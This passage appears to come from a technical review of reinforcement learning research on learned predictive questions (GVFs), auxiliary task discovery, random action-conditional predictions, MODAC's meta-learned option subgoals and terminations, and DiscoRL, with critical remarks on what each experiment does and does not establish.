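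Kearney, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making*, also let the agent use its predictions to choose actions. Their agent learns cumulants and policies, but γ stays fixed. In their test, Monsoon World, a farmer gets a reward of 1 for watering in a drought or for not watering in a monsoon. The farmer can't see the season, only whether the last action produced growth.

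An expert can solve the task with two GVFs, one predicting the time until watering produces growth and the other the time until watering fails to. When a GVF's event occurs, its cumulant is 1 and its γ is 0. The way the paper converts the predictions into times implies that γ is 0.9 until then.

The agent did no better than chance without predictions. It acted almost optimally with the expert's GVFs and about as well with two learned GVFs. The world has only four states, and the method was sensitive to the outer learner's step sizes.

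The outer score is the main task's squared temporal-difference error, again a measure of accuracy. This score can't degenerate in the same way, because the outer learner can't change the reward or the base discount. But a small error doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since an agent that acts badly can predict its low reward accurately.

*Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test* (Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues, 2022) avoids meta-gradients, which it describes as computationally demanding and hard to tune. Its agent keeps generating new auxiliary tasks and retains those whose features are most useful for the main task. Across several environments, this agent performed significantly better than agents with random auxiliary tasks or none.

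### Random questions as a control

Learned questions beat random ones in the 2019 experiments, as they should if learning the question matters. But Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* that random questions can work very well if they come from a richer family.

Each question concerns how much some random feature of the image will change. Many concern the change after a specific sequence of actions, such as going left and then up. The program builds the questions in layers. The bottom layer predicts discounted sums of the features, with a constant discount of 0.95. Each question in a higher layer specifies one action and predicts the sum, at the next step, of a feature and the answer to a question from the layer below. With eight layers above the bottom one, a game with four actions has 528 questions.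 The program draws them before training and never changes them.

Zheng and colleagues used a small empty room to show why the family matters. The agent had to learn the values of a random policy, with a reward at one cell by the top wall. Its only cumulant was 1 when it bumped into a wall. A discounted sum of bumps is the same in all four corners, so learning to predict it doesn't teach the encoder to tell the corners apart. The encoder does learn to distinguish them when it has to predict separately what would happen after each action. With sequences of three actions, an agent using the resulting features matched one trained directly on the values.

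In 49 Atari games, an agent whose encoder learned only from random questions did better overall than the same actor-critic agent trained directly on the reward. In 12 three-dimensional navigation tasks, it matched the reward-trained agent's final performance. In tests on six Atari games, both the action sequences and their length helped.

This changes how to interpret the weak random baseline from 2019. The baseline's questions were discounted sums under the agent's own policy, without specified actions, so it may have failed because of the type of question rather than because the questions were chosen randomly. Zheng and colleagues didn't include learned questions in their comparison, and the two papers use different agents, so neither paper establishes how much benefit comes from learning the questions within the same family of questions. Rafiee and colleagues' result suggests that selecting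 questions can still help.

An encoder can benefit from hundreds of random questions even if no single answer is useful, but an agent that acts on the answers needs at least one of them to contain the missing information, such as the time until the next season. Schlegel and colleagues found that the choice of questions also affected the speed of learning and the final accuracy in General Value Function Networks, where predictions make up the agent's memory.

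None of Zheng and colleagues' questions has a state-dependent ending. Each prediction uses a constant discount rate, a fixed number of steps, or both. Their success therefore shows that an encoder can learn well without such endings, but not whether learned endings would improve it.

### Subgoals with learned endings

An option needs a more specific ending than an auxiliary task, because the agent's next decision depends on where the option stops. Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals*, extend the two-level scheme to options with an agent called MODAC. It has four networks:

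- a manager, which picks an option or a single action and knows the current task;
- the option policies, which don't know the task;
- an option-reward network, which gives each option its own reward;
- a termination network, which gives each option its β(s).

The inner learner trains the manager on the main task's reward. It trains each option policy on that option's reward, with 1−β(s) as the discount, so the option reward and β together define a subgoal. Changing β can change which option policy is best, as in the corridor with two possible endings.

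As printed, the formula for the option's return raises the latest 1−β to the power of the number of steps, while a GVF multiplies the continuation probabilities along the path. If β is the same in every state, the two differ only by a constant factor.

The outer learner then runs the updated manager and options on new experience, possibly from another task, and adjusts the option rewards and terminations to raise the manager's return. The gradient passes through the option policies, so it measures how a different β would have changed what an option learned. It leaves out the direct effect of ending the option earlier or later, which option-critic's termination gradient measures.

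As in option-critic, the return alone gives the agent no reason to prefer long options, so Veeriah and colleagues add a penalty, called a switching cost, whenever an option stops. The penalty also applies to single actions and is included in the return that the outer learner uses. In a four-room grid world, a penalty of 0.05 produced the most useful options. The agent learned its subgoals, but the researchers still chose how strongly to favour long options.

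In that grid world, the training goals lay in three of the four rooms. Three of the four learned options each led to one of those rooms, and the fourth was redundant. The options lasted 5.46 steps on average. When the agent learned eight options instead, some had no clear subgoal or duplicated one another.

To test whether the options were reusable, the researchers froze them and trained a new manager on goals it hadn't seen. It learned substantially faster than an agent without options, and also faster than managers with options from option-critic or from MLSH, a method that trains fixed-length options on the task reward. The new manager picked an option in 56% of its decisions, which put options in control for more than 85% of the steps. It was no longer penalized for switching, so its frequent use of options is good evidence that they were useful in themselves.

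The results also held in larger environments. In four sets of three-dimensional mazes, MODAC used small mazes to learn options that lasted about 12 steps, and these options helped a new manager in large mazes. In four Atari games, it learned options of about 7 steps from tasks that involved controlling the image, without seeing the game's score. The researchers ignored the ends of episodes when training the Atari options, to keep information about the real task out of them. Taking those ends into account made later learning a little slower in two of the games.

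Most of these comparisons leave out the experience that MODAC used to learn its options, which was up to 200 million frames. In one set of mazes, the researchers limited option training to 5 or 10 million frames and included those frames in the comparison, and MODAC still learned faster than the agent without options.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of the learned termination function. MLSH has fixed option lengths, but it also lacks learned option rewards, so its weaker results could come from either difference. Testing a version of MODAC with learned rewards and fixed option lengths would separate the two. Veeriah and colleagues also leave open whether the method can find options suitable for planning.

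### Learned predictions without a stated question

Work on explicit questions continues in 2026 with *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading*, which presents meta-gradients as a way for agents to refine their own GVFs. Engineers who already know what they need to predict, as Yan and colleagues do for machine failures, can skip the search for questions.

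*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) drops the explicit question and uses an outer learner to discover the whole learning rule. Each agent makes extra predictions that have no preset meaning, and a shared neural network, the meta-network, determines how the agent updates these predictions and its policy. The outer learner adjusts the meta-network to improve the performance of a large population of agents, each in its own environment.

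The resulting rule, DiscoRL, outperformed many established algorithms, including in environments not used to discover it. Performance rose as the researchers added more varied training environments. They found that the extra predictions forecast, over moderate time scales, large rewards and how varied the agent's choices would be.

These predictions have no hand-written cumulant or continuation function. The score is still the agents' performance, as in the 2019 scheme, but termination is no longer a separate function that a designer can inspect, so researchers have to study trained agents to work out how far ahead a prediction looks.

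*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) keeps the ending explicit. It studies networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence, the kind of model behind chatbots, and describes controllers that act on such a network's internals. Each controller produces a long stretch of meaningful behaviour and has its own learned termination condition. An agent trained to choose among these controllers solved sparse-reward tasks where standard fine-tuning of the network failed. Choosing whole stretches of behaviour helps because the agent makes far fewer choices before it reaches a reward than it would by trying single actions.
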